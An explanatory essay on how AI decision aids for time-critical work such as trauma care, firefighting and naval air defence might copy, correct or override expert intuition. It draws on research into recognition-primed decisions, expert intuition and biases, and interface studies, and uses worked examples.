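# Should AI decision aids imitate expert intuition or correct it when time is short?

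## The question and the two research traditions behind it

A decision aid is a tool that helps a person choose what to do, such as a checklist, a risk score, or software that learns from records of past cases and displays a prediction or recommendation. Such software is hard to build for firefighters, trauma doctors, air traffic controllers and combat medics because they often decide within seconds or minutes, mostly by recognising the kind of situation they are in rather than by comparing options. A designer can make the software reproduce the way good experts decide, warn users when they are probably wrong, or act without them. The choice depends largely on how good expert intuition is, which psychologists have disputed for decades.

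In an invented case, a man arrives at a trauma centre after a car crash, with a fast pulse and a blood pressure that is low but not alarming. The doctor in charge has treated hundreds of such patients, and he seems to her to be frightened and in pain, not bleeding internally. She has about two minutes to decide whether to call for a large blood transfusion. A screen by the bed shows a 70 per cent chance that he needs one. He may bleed to death if she wrongly ignores the estimate, but a needless transfusion would expose him to other risks and use up blood that somebody else may need. She cannot say exactly what makes him look stable to her, and she has no time to find out how the software arrived at its number.

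The setting is realistic. Hospitals keep massive transfusion protocols, standing arrangements for getting blood products quickly to a patient with life-threatening bleeding. *Every Minute Counts* (Meyer, Vincent and colleagues, 2017) cites American guidance that the first cooler of blood should arrive within 15 minutes of the call, and ideally within 10. The doctor's two minutes add to that delay, which she can't remove. Software of this kind also exists. The review *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* (2026) covers models that predict bleeding and the need for transfusion, though researchers have not tested most of them on patients from outside the original data.

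### Intuition as recognition

The doctor's impression is an intuitive judgement because it came to her quickly and she is unaware of the cues that produced it. The standard account of such judgements comes from Herbert Simon, who helped to found both artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, Simon (1992) says that something in the situation serves as a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer. He concludes, "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." He compares it to recognising a friend. We know at once who it is, but we can't list the features we relied on, or describe them well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out of a crowd.

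Simon also saw no conflict between intuition and analysis. A chess master in a tournament spends much time working out possible continuations. When playing many weak opponents at once, the same master moves almost entirely by recognition and plays only a little worse.

Simon's account describes intuition that works. People also have quick, compelling impressions with no skill behind them, and these feel the same. "Intuitive judgement" here covers both kinds. Whether an intuitive judgement is right depends largely on how regular the environment is and how much chance the person has had to learn those regularities.

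### Two traditions and their standards

Naturalistic decision-making is a research tradition that studies how experienced people decide in real, pressured settings. Its best-known founder is the psychologist Gary Klein. Klein (2011), in *Insight*, recalls that in 1984 the US Army asked for research on life-and-death decisions under extreme time pressure, and that his team chose to interview firefighters instead of running a laboratory experiment. The first commander he spoke to said he could not remember ever making a decision and just followed procedures, but nobody had written those procedures down. Interest grew after the cruiser USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and a 1989 conference brought together researchers studying pilots, nurses, naval officers and nuclear plant operators. Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, gives the group's definition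 of a decision as committing to a course of action where plausible alternatives exist, even if the person never considers them. This definition fits the commander's account well. The group's main product is the recognition-primed decision model, in which experts act on the first option that seems workable. These researchers usually define good performance as that of the best people in the trade, whom they identify mostly by asking colleagues.

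The heuristics and biases tradition compares people's judgements with statistical or logical standards. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began it around 1970, and it owes a lot to a 1954 book by Paul Meehl. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared the forecasts of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas nearly always won. Kahneman read Meehl in 1955 while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure that he could tell who would do well, but results from the training school showed that his assessments were close to worthless. The tradition takes its name from the mental short cuts, or heuristics, that people use to judge probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, say that these short cuts are generally useful but sometimes cause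 severe and systematic errors. In this tradition, good performance means making the best possible use of the available information, whether or not any human being manages it.

One of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments shows how such a standard works. They gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely it was that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some participants heard that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that the numbers were the other way round. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for updating a belief on new evidence, says that the odds after reading a sketch equal the odds before reading it, multiplied by how strongly the sketch points to an engineer. The sketches were the same for everyone, so that multiplier cancels out when we compare the two sets of participants. What remains is the ratio of the starting odds:

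(70/30) ÷ (30/70) = (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4

People who heard "70 engineers" should therefore have given odds about 5.4 times as high as the other group's, but the two groups gave nearly identical answers. The researchers could count this as an error without knowing the real profession of anyone in the sketches or asking whether someone else would have done better.

Both traditions can be right about the same expert because their standards differ. Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed before publishing a joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). It points out that experienced clinicians may well predict better than novices and still do worse than a linear model, a formula that adds up a few measurements, each with a fixed weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that newly qualified doctors judge the need for blood correctly in 70 patients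 out of 100, our trauma doctor in 80, and a formula in 85. A naturalistic researcher would want to know how she gets ten more patients right than her juniors, while a heuristics-and-biases researcher would focus on the five more she could have got right with the information in front of her.

These two gaps call for different aids. A perfect copy of the senior doctor would raise her juniors from 70 to 80, a large gain, but would not help her. To raise her from 80 to 85, the software has to contradict her, and mostly when she is wrong.

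Neither standard is complete. If a whole profession shares a mistake, a comparison with its best members won't reveal it. Comparing experts with a formula requires an outcome that someone can define and measure, and much expert work has several outcomes at once. Colleagues judge a fire captain by whether the fire went out and by how much of the building is left. Klein (2015), in *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making*, complains that researchers in the rival tradition mainly study people with no experience of the task and focus so much on errors that they undervalue expertise. He grants that their view holds best where the environment is chaotic or feedback is poor. Kahneman, introducing Klein's 2011 talk, called him "somewhat biased in favor of raw intuition". In their joint paper, the two describe their sharpest remaining differences as emotional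 rather than intellectual, which seems a fair reading.

### What a machine can copy, correct or take over

An emulating aid is a decision aid built to reproduce an expert's process, judgements, values or working style. People who propose to "imitate the expert" don't always say which of these they mean, though each leads to quite different software.

Copying the process means building a program that follows the same steps as an expert. Simon thought this was entirely practical. He described programs made of if-then rules, in which symptoms trigger a diagnosis and the diagnosis triggers the retrieval of a treatment, much as he believed happens in a doctor's memory. In the trauma room, such an aid would check for the same cues as a senior surgeon, and the doctor could follow what it was doing.

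Copying experts' judgements requires no knowledge of how the experts reach them. The builder collects past cases with the experts' answers and fits a model that gives the same answers, even if it computes them differently. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, say that builders of predictive models for medicine mostly do this because human decisions are convenient to train on and score against. They also warn that records of these decisions contain doctors' mistakes, which the model may repeat.

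Two doctors can agree that a patient has a 40 per cent chance of heavy bleeding and still act differently because their values differ. One may mind a missed bleed far more than wasted blood. An aid could learn how a particular doctor weighs these two harms and recommend accordingly. A measurable tendency like this is called a decision-making attribute. Another example is how far a combat medic puts personal safety first. Working style can matter even when no values are at stake. Two air traffic controllers may safely separate the same pair of aircraft by turning different ones. Software gives conformal advice when it offers each controller the solution he or she would have picked.

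A correcting aid predicts the outcome without using the expert's answer, ideally from records of what happened to earlier patients, and flags when the expert is probably wrong. Correcting experts and copying them can overlap, as they do in predicting transfusion. According to *Artificial intelligence in emergency trauma perioperative management* (2026), a review, models in this field predict "massive transfusion", defined as at least ten units of red blood cells within 24 hours or at least five within four hours. But doctors decide how many units to give, so a model trained on that count learns partly what patients needed and partly what doctors tend to do. A hospital that buys the model to check its doctors is therefore partly comparing them with other doctors.

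Automatic override goes further than either kind of advice because the machine acts without the operator's choice or against it. In the invented case, the software itself would send for the blood.

Advice also varies in how much of the thinking it leaves to the person receiving it. Sokol and colleagues object that most so-called decision support gives doctors a ready-made conclusion that competes with their own judgement. They would prefer tools that help doctors to reason. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of how AI information enters complex decisions, notes that other recent work argues the same. It adds that existing theory doesn't explain how clinicians fit such information into their reasoning when it clashes with their intuition. Tools that help doctors to reason are attractive when there is time to use them, but two minutes leaves little room for that.

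### Why thinking longer may not help

A time-critical decision is one that loses much or all of its value if it is delayed by seconds or minutes. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz and the surgeon Adam Seiver put this into the language of decision theory. Horvitz and Seiver (1997), in *Time-Critical Action*, write *u*(*A*, *H*, *t*) for the value of taking action *A* after a delay *t* when the true state of affairs is *H*. Nobody knows *H* for certain, so the expected value of an action is an average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities given the evidence *E*:

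EU(*A*, *t*) = Σ *p*(*H* | *E*) × *u*(*A*, *H*, *t*), summed over the possible states *H*

The expected cost of delayed action is then the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action later:

cost of delay = max EU(*A*, now) − max EU(*A*, *t*)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the trauma doctor has seen the screen and puts the chance of heavy bleeding at 40 per cent. A patient who is bleeding heavily has a 90 per cent chance of survival with blood now, 80 per cent with blood in five minutes, and 50 per cent without it. A patient who isn't has a 97 per cent chance with a transfusion, whenever he gets it, and 99 per cent without. Average survival is then 94.2 per cent if she gives blood now and 90.2 per cent if she gives it in five minutes. If a perfect test could settle the question in those five minutes, she would treat only the patients who need blood, and average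 survival would be 91.4 per cent. The test would add 1.2 points, but waiting for it would take away 4, so she does better to give blood at once, even though the patient probably isn't bleeding heavily.

How a loss grows with delay matters as well as its size. Horvitz and Seiver distinguish urgency, where value keeps falling as time passes, from a deadline, where delay does little or no harm until some moment and a great deal after it. A person who knows the deadline can use the time before it to think, with little or no loss. Severe bleeding looks more like urgency. AABB's *Earlier Transfusion of Whole Blood Linked to Improved Survival* (2024) reports a study in which each extra minute before a whole blood transfusion was associated with a higher risk of death.

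Most advice about doubtful intuition assumes there is time to stop and check. Kahneman and Tversky's first joint study urged scientists to compute their sample sizes instead of choosing them by feel. A scientist can spend an afternoon on that, but a fire commander has to decide quickly. Fires grow exponentially, and Klein remarks in his 2008 article that a fire would be out of control by the time a commander finished deliberating fully. He recommends strengthening intuition through richer experience, which has to happen long before the emergency.

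In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, Horvitz and Barry (1995) worked on displays for the NASA engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. If an engine developed a fault during a burn, continuing could destroy it, but stopping too early could leave the Shuttle short of the speed it needed. Any extra data on the screen took the engineers time to read. Horvitz and Barry therefore valued a piece of information by how much it would improve the engineer's choice, which is zero if the choice stays the same, and subtracted the harm caused by the delay.

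The same arithmetic applies to a warning from an AI aid. Fitting a formula to the records of thousands of patients is slow, but it can be done months ahead, and the calculation for one patient then takes an instant. So the statistical check that Kahneman would recommend can now reach the doctor about as fast as her own hunch. But she still needs time to read the estimate, see that it contradicts her hunch and decide which to believe, and a bleeding patient keeps losing blood in the meantime.

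## How experts recognise a situation and act on the first workable option

Copying an expert's process in software requires knowing its steps. The best-known account of decisions made in seconds is the recognition-primed decision model. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, derived it from interviews with fire commanders, and Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, set it out again for a wider range of rapid decisions.

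### From cues to an order

A commander arriving at a fire notices cues such as the colour of the smoke, the age of the building and how fast the flames are spreading. These cues, together with his goals and his sense of what is causing what, match a pattern he has built up over many earlier fires. Recognising the pattern leads him to expect certain developments and brings to mind a few standard responses, starting with the most typical.

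He considers one response at a time, starting with that first one, and never compares two side by side. If there is time, he imagines carrying out the response in this particular building, which researchers call mental simulation. If it works in his imagination, he gives the order. If it runs into trouble, he changes it, and if no change helps, he drops it and imagines the next response. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* adds that a failed simulation may also make the expert reassess the situation.

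One commander in the 1988 study went to a suspected basement fire in an apartment building. On the way he guessed that rubbish was burning, and he saw no smoke at the front to change his mind. In the basement he found flames all round the laundry chute, spreading up past the ceiling. The standard response to a fire climbing a vertical shaft is to attack it from above, so he sent a hose to the second floor. He didn't consider evacuating the building because he thought he could contain the fire.

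Then he found that the fire had already passed the third floor, and saw smoke coming from the eaves at the front. He pictured how the flames must have run up the chute, hit the ceiling of the fourth floor and spread along the hall. He now recognised the fire as a threat to the people inside rather than one he could contain. He called at once for more crews to search the fourth floor and to protect the front stairway, which had hardly mattered a few minutes earlier.

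The hose was the first response he thought of, and he used it. In another case, the first response would not have worked. A semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a road sign after jumping off an overpass, and two firefighters had climbed out to hold her. Their commander first thought of the usual rescue harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and his crew, and he thought that fastening the harness from behind would strain her back. He next considered a rescue strap, which had the same drawback, and then a different way of using the strap, which was too complicated to explain to the crew. Finally he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. It fastens easily from behind, so he sent for it, less than a minute after arriving at the scene.

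Firefighters wear the belt over thick coats, so it was too loose for the slim woman, who slipped through it and fell into the arms of a second crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Fire crews had stopped thinking of rope as a main rescue tool, so he never considered it. Experts can use mental simulation to reject a bad option, but not to come up with a good one they haven't thought of.

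The method suits emergencies because the commander has an option from the start and can stop checking it and act whenever the fire forces him to. If he listed every option and scored each for safety, speed and cost, he would have no answer until he finished scoring.

### What the fire commanders reported

Klein and colleagues had instead expected commanders under time pressure to compare just two options, a hypothesis they considered radical. They interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 demanding incidents. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and asked, for each point where he could have acted differently, what he had known, what else he had considered and how he had chosen. They looked first for signs of deliberate comparison and tried other descriptions only when they found none. Any pressure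 from the interviewers should therefore have produced more reports of comparison.

The researchers identified 156 decision points, and the officers estimated that they took less than a minute to decide at 78 per cent of them. The researchers counted one fire, at an oil pumping station, separately because it was so unlike the others.

| How the commander decided | Pumping station fire | All other incidents |
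|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and acted | 10 | 117 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Invented a new option | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 22 | 134 |

Overall, the officers recognised the situation and acted in 127 cases, or 81 per cent, and compared options in 18, or just under 12 per cent. (The same report's discussion gives 16.) Even when they compared options, they usually decided on the basis of one overriding consideration. For example, an officer who had to get a man into an attic after the stairs had burned down chose a ladder rather than the remains of the staircase because it was safer.

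The pumping station fire shows how experience with similar fires helps commanders decide. A storage tank had ruptured in midwinter, and the burning oil made a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. Crews came from six small towns, and none had faced such a fire. They spent two days arguing over what to do and a third just planning. "Our heads were like stone," one commander said. The fire took a week to contain, largely with the help of consultants who had dealt with fires of that size and saw immediately what to do. The local chiefs were experienced, but they had no pattern for this fire. They also often decided as a group, which may partly explain why they compared options.

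The 12 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends on how the researchers counted decisions. Most of the officers did not think they had made any, so the researchers counted a decision point wherever they could find at least two possible actions. To find a second action, they sometimes asked what a novice might foolishly have done, or suggested an alternative themselves. Each decision point added this way lowered the share in which the commander had compared options. It is safer to conclude that commanders seldom compared options than to rely on any exact percentage.

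All of the evidence is also retrospective. Eleven of the incidents were about three years old or older when the officers described them, and people have limited access to their own thinking even immediately afterwards. The researchers did not formally check whether two people would code an interview the same way, and they offered the model only as a hypothesis. They chose officers for their rank and experience, and some fire departments picked which officers the researchers could meet.

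The study did not score whether the decisions were right, which is its biggest gap for anyone designing an aid. The researchers noticed some errors of judgement but were interested in the process. Kahneman and Klein report that later studies found the same process in military command, system design and the management of offshore oil installations. Those studies make the description more believable, but they don't show that a commander who recognises a situation and acts does better than one who compares options, or that software should copy this approach.

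### Cues that experts cannot name at first

A designer copying expert recognition also has to know which cues the software needs, and experts often leave these out when they explain their work. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer, 2019) cites an estimate that medical experts explaining a procedure to novices omit about 70 per cent of the decisions it requires.

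In the best-known example, some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but could not explain how when researchers asked. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study in which Crandall and Getchell-Reiter drew out the nurses' cues by asking them to recall particular babies they had cared for. According to Zehnder and colleagues, 36 per cent of the cues that nurses had used to identify early infection correctly were missing from the medical literature and from training materials. These included poor muscle tone, swelling and what the nurses called "sick eyes". A few cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so software based on adult textbooks would have misread them.

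For a follow-up study, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) interviewed neonatal intensive care nurses about necrotising enterocolitis, a disease of premature and underweight babies in which part of the bowel dies. It killed 20 to 40 per cent of the babies who developed it. The early signs are hard to interpret because nearly every baby in intensive care shows some of them at some point. Militello asked each nurse to recall a baby in whom she had suspected the disease and been right. Together they built a timeline, and the interviewer asked what the nurse had seen and thought at each stage. The nurse then described a case where she had suspected the disease and been wrong, and one where she had missed it or blamed something else.

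Militello marked 117 points in the transcripts at which a nurse's view of the baby had changed and counted the cues mentioned at each. The nurses' approach was quite easy to write down. One or two early bowel signs, such as a growing waistline, made them mildly suspicious, and they began to look for more. Two or more such signs plus signs of infection, such as a change of colour or unusual inactivity, usually led them to notify a doctor or the nurse in charge so that the team could stop feeding the baby. They called the doctor immediately for a late sign, such as a hard abdomen or visible blood in the stool. Experienced nurses also checked each odd sign against the baby's chart in case it had a harmless explanation.

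A programmer could turn most of this into rules in an afternoon. But the rules would be based on how often nurses mentioned each cue in remembered cases, and Militello did not test them on new babies. She also found few differences between 14 nurses whom managers had nominated as experts and five with only one to three years in intensive care, and suggests that two years may be enough to learn the skill. The managers' nominations may also have been a poor guide to who was best at spotting this disease. With only five nurses in the second group, the study is too small to show which explanation is right.

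Interviews like these show what experts look at, but not how often they are right. *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills*, a 2026 review, found eleven papers in which senior nurses described knowing by intuition that a patient was getting worse. It stresses the value of this when vital signs are still normal, but the evidence is the nurses' own accounts. *Clinician observation of physiological trend monitoring to identify late-onset sepsis* tested a narrower skill. Clinicians looked at graphs of newborn babies' vital signs and judged which babies had developed sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The median clinician judged 67 per cent of the recordings correctly, or 82 per cent when very confident, but recognised only 53 per cent of the babies with sepsis. Advanced neonatal nurse practitioners did better than the other professions, which suggests real skill. None of the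 clinicians could see the babies, however, so they could not use cues such as sick eyes.

The interview method is still in use. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) describes how researchers used interviews about recognising sepsis to write realistic scenarios for training student nurses.

### When the wrong pattern fits

Recognition is most dangerous when an unfamiliar situation looks like a familiar one. The pumping station crews knew that they did not understand their situation, but in the model, an expert who has matched the wrong pattern does not find out until an expectation fails.

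In the fire study, an officer led his crew into a burning house, found what seemed to be the source of the fire at the back and turned the hose on it. The water had less effect than it should have. The house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet, and he could not understand why. He ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed within a minute. The real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he reacted to a mismatch between what he felt and heard and what he would expect from the kind of fire he had assumed.

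On 3 July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes were fighting Iranian gunboats when an aircraft approached. They mistook it, Iran Air Flight 655, for an F-14 fighter and shot it down. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that 290 people died.

Fogarty (1988), in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, delivered the official findings less than four weeks later. They contradicted much of what Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first told the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares the two accounts. Crowe had said that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal air corridor. It was actually climbing at 400 to 475 miles an hour, inside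 the corridor.

The crew was already in a gunfight and could easily take the aircraft for an attacking fighter. The ship had labelled it "unidentified, assumed hostile", and a crewman reported an identification signal used by military aircraft. Its steady climb should have counted against an attack, much as the heat and quiet counted against an ordinary house fire. But the captain heard that the aircraft was descending. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* traces this to a mix-up over track numbers, the labels that a ship's computers give to radar contacts. The report correctly described a different aircraft. The commander of another American ship, USS Sides, was watching the same flight on radar and judged it was not a threat.

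The fire officer felt the heat himself, whereas the captain depended on screens and what other people told him. One wrong report could make evidence against the pattern he had recognised look like evidence for it.

Misrecognition doesn't fully explain the captain's decision to fire. In the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Crowe points out that the report of a descent came after the captain had received permission to fire and only 20 to 30 seconds before he did. He also argues that the crew would have treated the aircraft as a potential threat even without the report of a military signal. The captain was looking for clear evidence that it was harmless and never got any, and under that rule anything the crew failed to recognise in time remained a target.

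### Displays for naval officers

After the shootdown, the US Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. It produced displays for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer who works beside him. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, based the design on earlier studies of how such officers think. When assessing a situation, the officers matched its features to past experience in 87 per cent of the exchanges of information. In another 12 per cent, they built a story to explain events that fitted nothing they knew. They chose tactics almost entirely by recognising which ones applied.

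In tests on the Navy's existing equipment, officers had made errors very similar to those on the Vincennes. They confused track 7003 with track 7033 and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some kept their first opinion of a contact regardless of what they learned later.

The new displays therefore showed an aircraft's recent history. When an officer selected an aircraft, one panel plotted its height and distance, replayed its path, and showed the range of its weapons and the ship's own. In the later version, an arrow showed whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, which officers on older systems had to work out. Another panel listed the planned responses to that type of contact, the best time for each, and those already taken. For puzzling contacts, a further panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment and what an officer would have to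 assume to believe it. To treat an aircraft as a threat, for instance, he might have to assume that it was carrying a weapon, and he could then send a friendly aircraft to check.

Eight experienced teams tried an early version of the displays in a simulator. Each team ran two crowded peacekeeping scenarios with the displays added to its usual equipment and two without them. With the displays, the teams picked out significantly more of the contacts that a separate panel of five experts considered critical. The improvement appeared early and midway through a scenario but not late, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious by then. The teams were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking one another for basic data. The officers rated the displays 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness.

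These are good results, though they come from only eight teams. The new displays put more on the screen as well as organising it better, and Morrison and colleagues could not measure what each panel contributed. We therefore can't tell how much of the benefit came from fitting the displays to how officers recognise situations and how much came from showing altitude clearly. For the problem that started the programme, attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, the evidence is officers' opinion that the panel of reasons for and against would help.

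The panel that came closest to recognising threats for the officers used coloured squares to show how well a contact fitted the template of a known threat. The officers disliked it and did not use it as intended, so the designers removed it from the next version. The officers, who match patterns all day, apparently preferred to see the cues and do the matching themselves. This was one panel in one study, and the officers might have accepted a better version.

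In 1988, Klein and colleagues predicted that experts under time pressure would ignore aids that offered them options, or do worse with them, and that they would make better decisions with aids that helped them understand the situation. The naval displays support the second prediction. The first looks too broad, because the panel of planned responses was among those the officers used most. It differed from the menu Klein and colleagues had in mind because it showed what doctrine prescribed for that type of contact, so officers did not have to weigh alternatives.

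### Simpler aids in medicine

An aid built around recognition does not need a computer. Zehnder and colleagues describe a trolley for anaesthetists dealing with a patient whose airway is hard to keep open. Interviews had shown that success depended mainly on where the equipment was, so the designers arranged the trolley so that seeing the right tool would help prompt the right action. The review does not report a measured effect for the trolley.

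Some decision aids tell staff what to do next. In simulated resuscitations of newborn babies, teams given visual and spoken prompts scored 94 to 95 per cent on ventilating the baby with a mask, against 55 to 80 per cent for teams without them. For chest compressions, the scores were 82 to 93 per cent against 71 to 81. Resuscitation largely follows a standard sequence, so the prompts could be right without being based on any understanding of the particular baby. A fire commander's next step depends far more on the particular building.

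A fire commander's expectations may be easier to build into a machine than his choices. At a plastics factory fire in the 1988 study, one commander knew that the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if his hoses were hitting the source. It stayed dark, so he concluded that the fire was further inside. A timer and a camera could make the same check and alert a commander who was too busy to notice. But the camera would have to distinguish smoke from steam, day and night, and a false alarm might lead him to move crews away from the right spot.

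## When fast expert judgement deserves trust

Software that copies how a fire commander recognises a situation will also copy his mistakes, so its designer needs to know when such quick judgements are usually right. Kahneman and Klein, who had expected to disagree on many points, concluded in a joint 2009 paper that people develop skilled intuition only if their environment contains valid cues and they get a proper chance to learn them.

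### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

The validity of an environment is how reliably the cues a person can observe predict what happens next. Kahneman and Klein think it very likely that a burning building shows signs before it collapses, and that a baby shows early signs of infection. Experts don't need to be able to name these cues, and the neonatal nurses at first couldn't, but the cues have to exist. Such cues mostly don't exist for share prices, because if public information could predict that a share would rise, traders would already have bought it and pushed the price up.

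Long-term political forecasting seems just as hopeless. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts' forecasts of political and economic events and found after fifteen years that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, because history is too complex for anyone to forecast that far ahead.

An environment can have high validity and still be very uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands but wins over time because some bets are better than others. Kahneman and Klein describe warfare the same way. A single bad outcome is therefore weak evidence that the judgement behind it was bad.

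Even where good cues exist, people need long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn them. Chess masters are an extreme case, with an estimated 10,000 hours of practice and 50,000 to 100,000 stored patterns, and most skills take far less practice. Fire commanders also learn from fires they have only imagined or discussed with colleagues, which matters because nobody attends enough large fires to learn from those alone.

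### Why wrong intuitions feel right

An answer may come to mind even when people have no skill at a task. One source of wrong answers is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just heard. Suppose a researcher asks one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, asks another group the same about $30,000, and then has everyone estimate the average price. Kahneman and Klein would expect the two groups' estimates to differ by about $35,000, half the gap between the anchors. The high number makes people think of Mercedes and BMWs, while the low one makes them think of Volkswagens. People confidently deny that the number affected them. Researchers have found large anchoring effects in courtrooms and property deals as well as in laboratories, and a first radio report of "about five injured" could plausibly skew a rescue team's estimate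 in the same way.

People also answer an easier question in place of the one they face, which psychologists call attribute substitution. Julie is about to graduate from university and could read fluently at the age of four. Asked to guess her average grade, most people immediately think of one that is about as impressive as her early reading. But early reading is a weak guide to university grades, so the best guess is much closer to the average. If we measure both in standard deviations from the mean, a common unit for how unusual a score is, the best straight-line prediction is

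predicted grade = *r* × reading score

where *r* is the correlation between the two, which is 0 if they have no linear relationship and 1 if they rise together perfectly. Suppose, with invented figures, that Julie's reading was two standard deviations above average, which puts her in the top 2 or 3 per cent, and that *r* is 0.3. Her expected grade is only 0.6 standard deviations above average, or roughly the top 27 per cent.

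The trauma doctor from the invented case could make the same mistake by answering the easy question of whether the man looks like he is dying instead of the hard question of whether he is bleeding internally. If his appearance is only loosely connected with bleeding, it should change her estimate only a little.

Kahneman and Klein say that experts can't tell their correct intuitions from their mistaken ones by how they feel. Confidence depends largely on whether the information fits together, not on how reliable it is. Three colleagues who repeat the same false report can make a commander surer without giving him any new evidence. People also skip easy checks. When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, about half the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT answer that the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents,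 and adding up the two prices would have shown them that 10 was too high.

In the study of clinicians reading graphs of newborn babies' vital signs, accuracy rose with confidence, but the median clinician was still wrong in nearly one in five very confident judgements. An aid that gave no advice whenever the expert was very confident would miss all of those mistakes.

Experts are better at noticing that a situation is odd, as the fire officer did when he ordered his crew out of the hot, quiet house, than at knowing whether their own hunches are sound. Kahneman and Klein treat noticing such oddities as a real skill, separate from judging one's own hunches. The experts Klein studied also seemed less prone to overconfidence than those Kahneman studied, perhaps partly because their mistakes could hurt them personally. Weather forecasters and engineers often refuse to give an opinion outside their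 field.

### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

A physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital was famous for predicting typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He made his predictions by feeling each patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients, and he was always right. Lewis Thomas, the medical writer who told the story, thought the physician was spreading the disease himself.

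The physician had plenty of practice and quick, clear feedback, but the feedback was all misleading. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) explains such cases by comparing the situations people learn from with those they later judge. The two match in a kind environment, apart from random variation, but differ systematically in a wicked one.

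Their main example is a manager who uses a test to choose staff. The manager never finds out how rejected applicants would have done. If new recruits get excellent mentors, their good work makes the test look better than it is. If the best candidates stop applying without the manager noticing, lessons from earlier years no longer apply. More cases may not help, because they may all contain the same distortion.

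Medicine is especially exposed to this. The essay *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who points out that a weather forecast doesn't change the weather, whereas a physician acts on a diagnosis and so changes what happens to the patient. A doctor who gives blood to everyone who looks pale will see many recover but never learn which ones didn't need it.

Software can learn the same wrong lesson. A program trained on the typhoid ward's records would have rated the physician's forecasts as an almost perfect predictor of the disease. It could not have identified the cause unless the records also showed who had washed their hands.

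### Trust the task, not the person

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed evidence on which professions develop real expertise. Kahneman and Klein summarise his lists:

| Experienced people perform well | Experienced people perform poorly | On both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

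People did well where outcomes were predictable and they had plenty of experience and good feedback. It also helped if the thing they were judging stayed the same while they looked at it, which a fire or a bleeding patient does not. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, also used this pattern to explain part of the disagreement about experts between decision researchers and cognitive scientists. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied experts in fields like physics.

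Nurses, physicians and auditors are on both lists because they are skilled at some of their tasks but not others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at sensing fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail.

Klein thinks mostly of people doing their usual job in an unfamiliar situation, such as firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat protection. Kahneman thinks more of people applying their knowledge to a different question. A psychotherapist may know a patient well and get steady feedback on predictions about the next session, but hear little about how the patient is doing ten years later. The therapist may still feel just as sure about the long-term predictions because the short-term ones have so often been right.

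A designer should therefore decide how far to trust an expert task by task. Dalgleish (2010), in *Expertise of Court Judges*, likewise argues for assessing experts on the specific tasks they do. Rank, years of service and reputation are poor substitutes for this, although some studies of expertise rely on reputation, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*. They define expertise partly by superior performance that a person can repeat.

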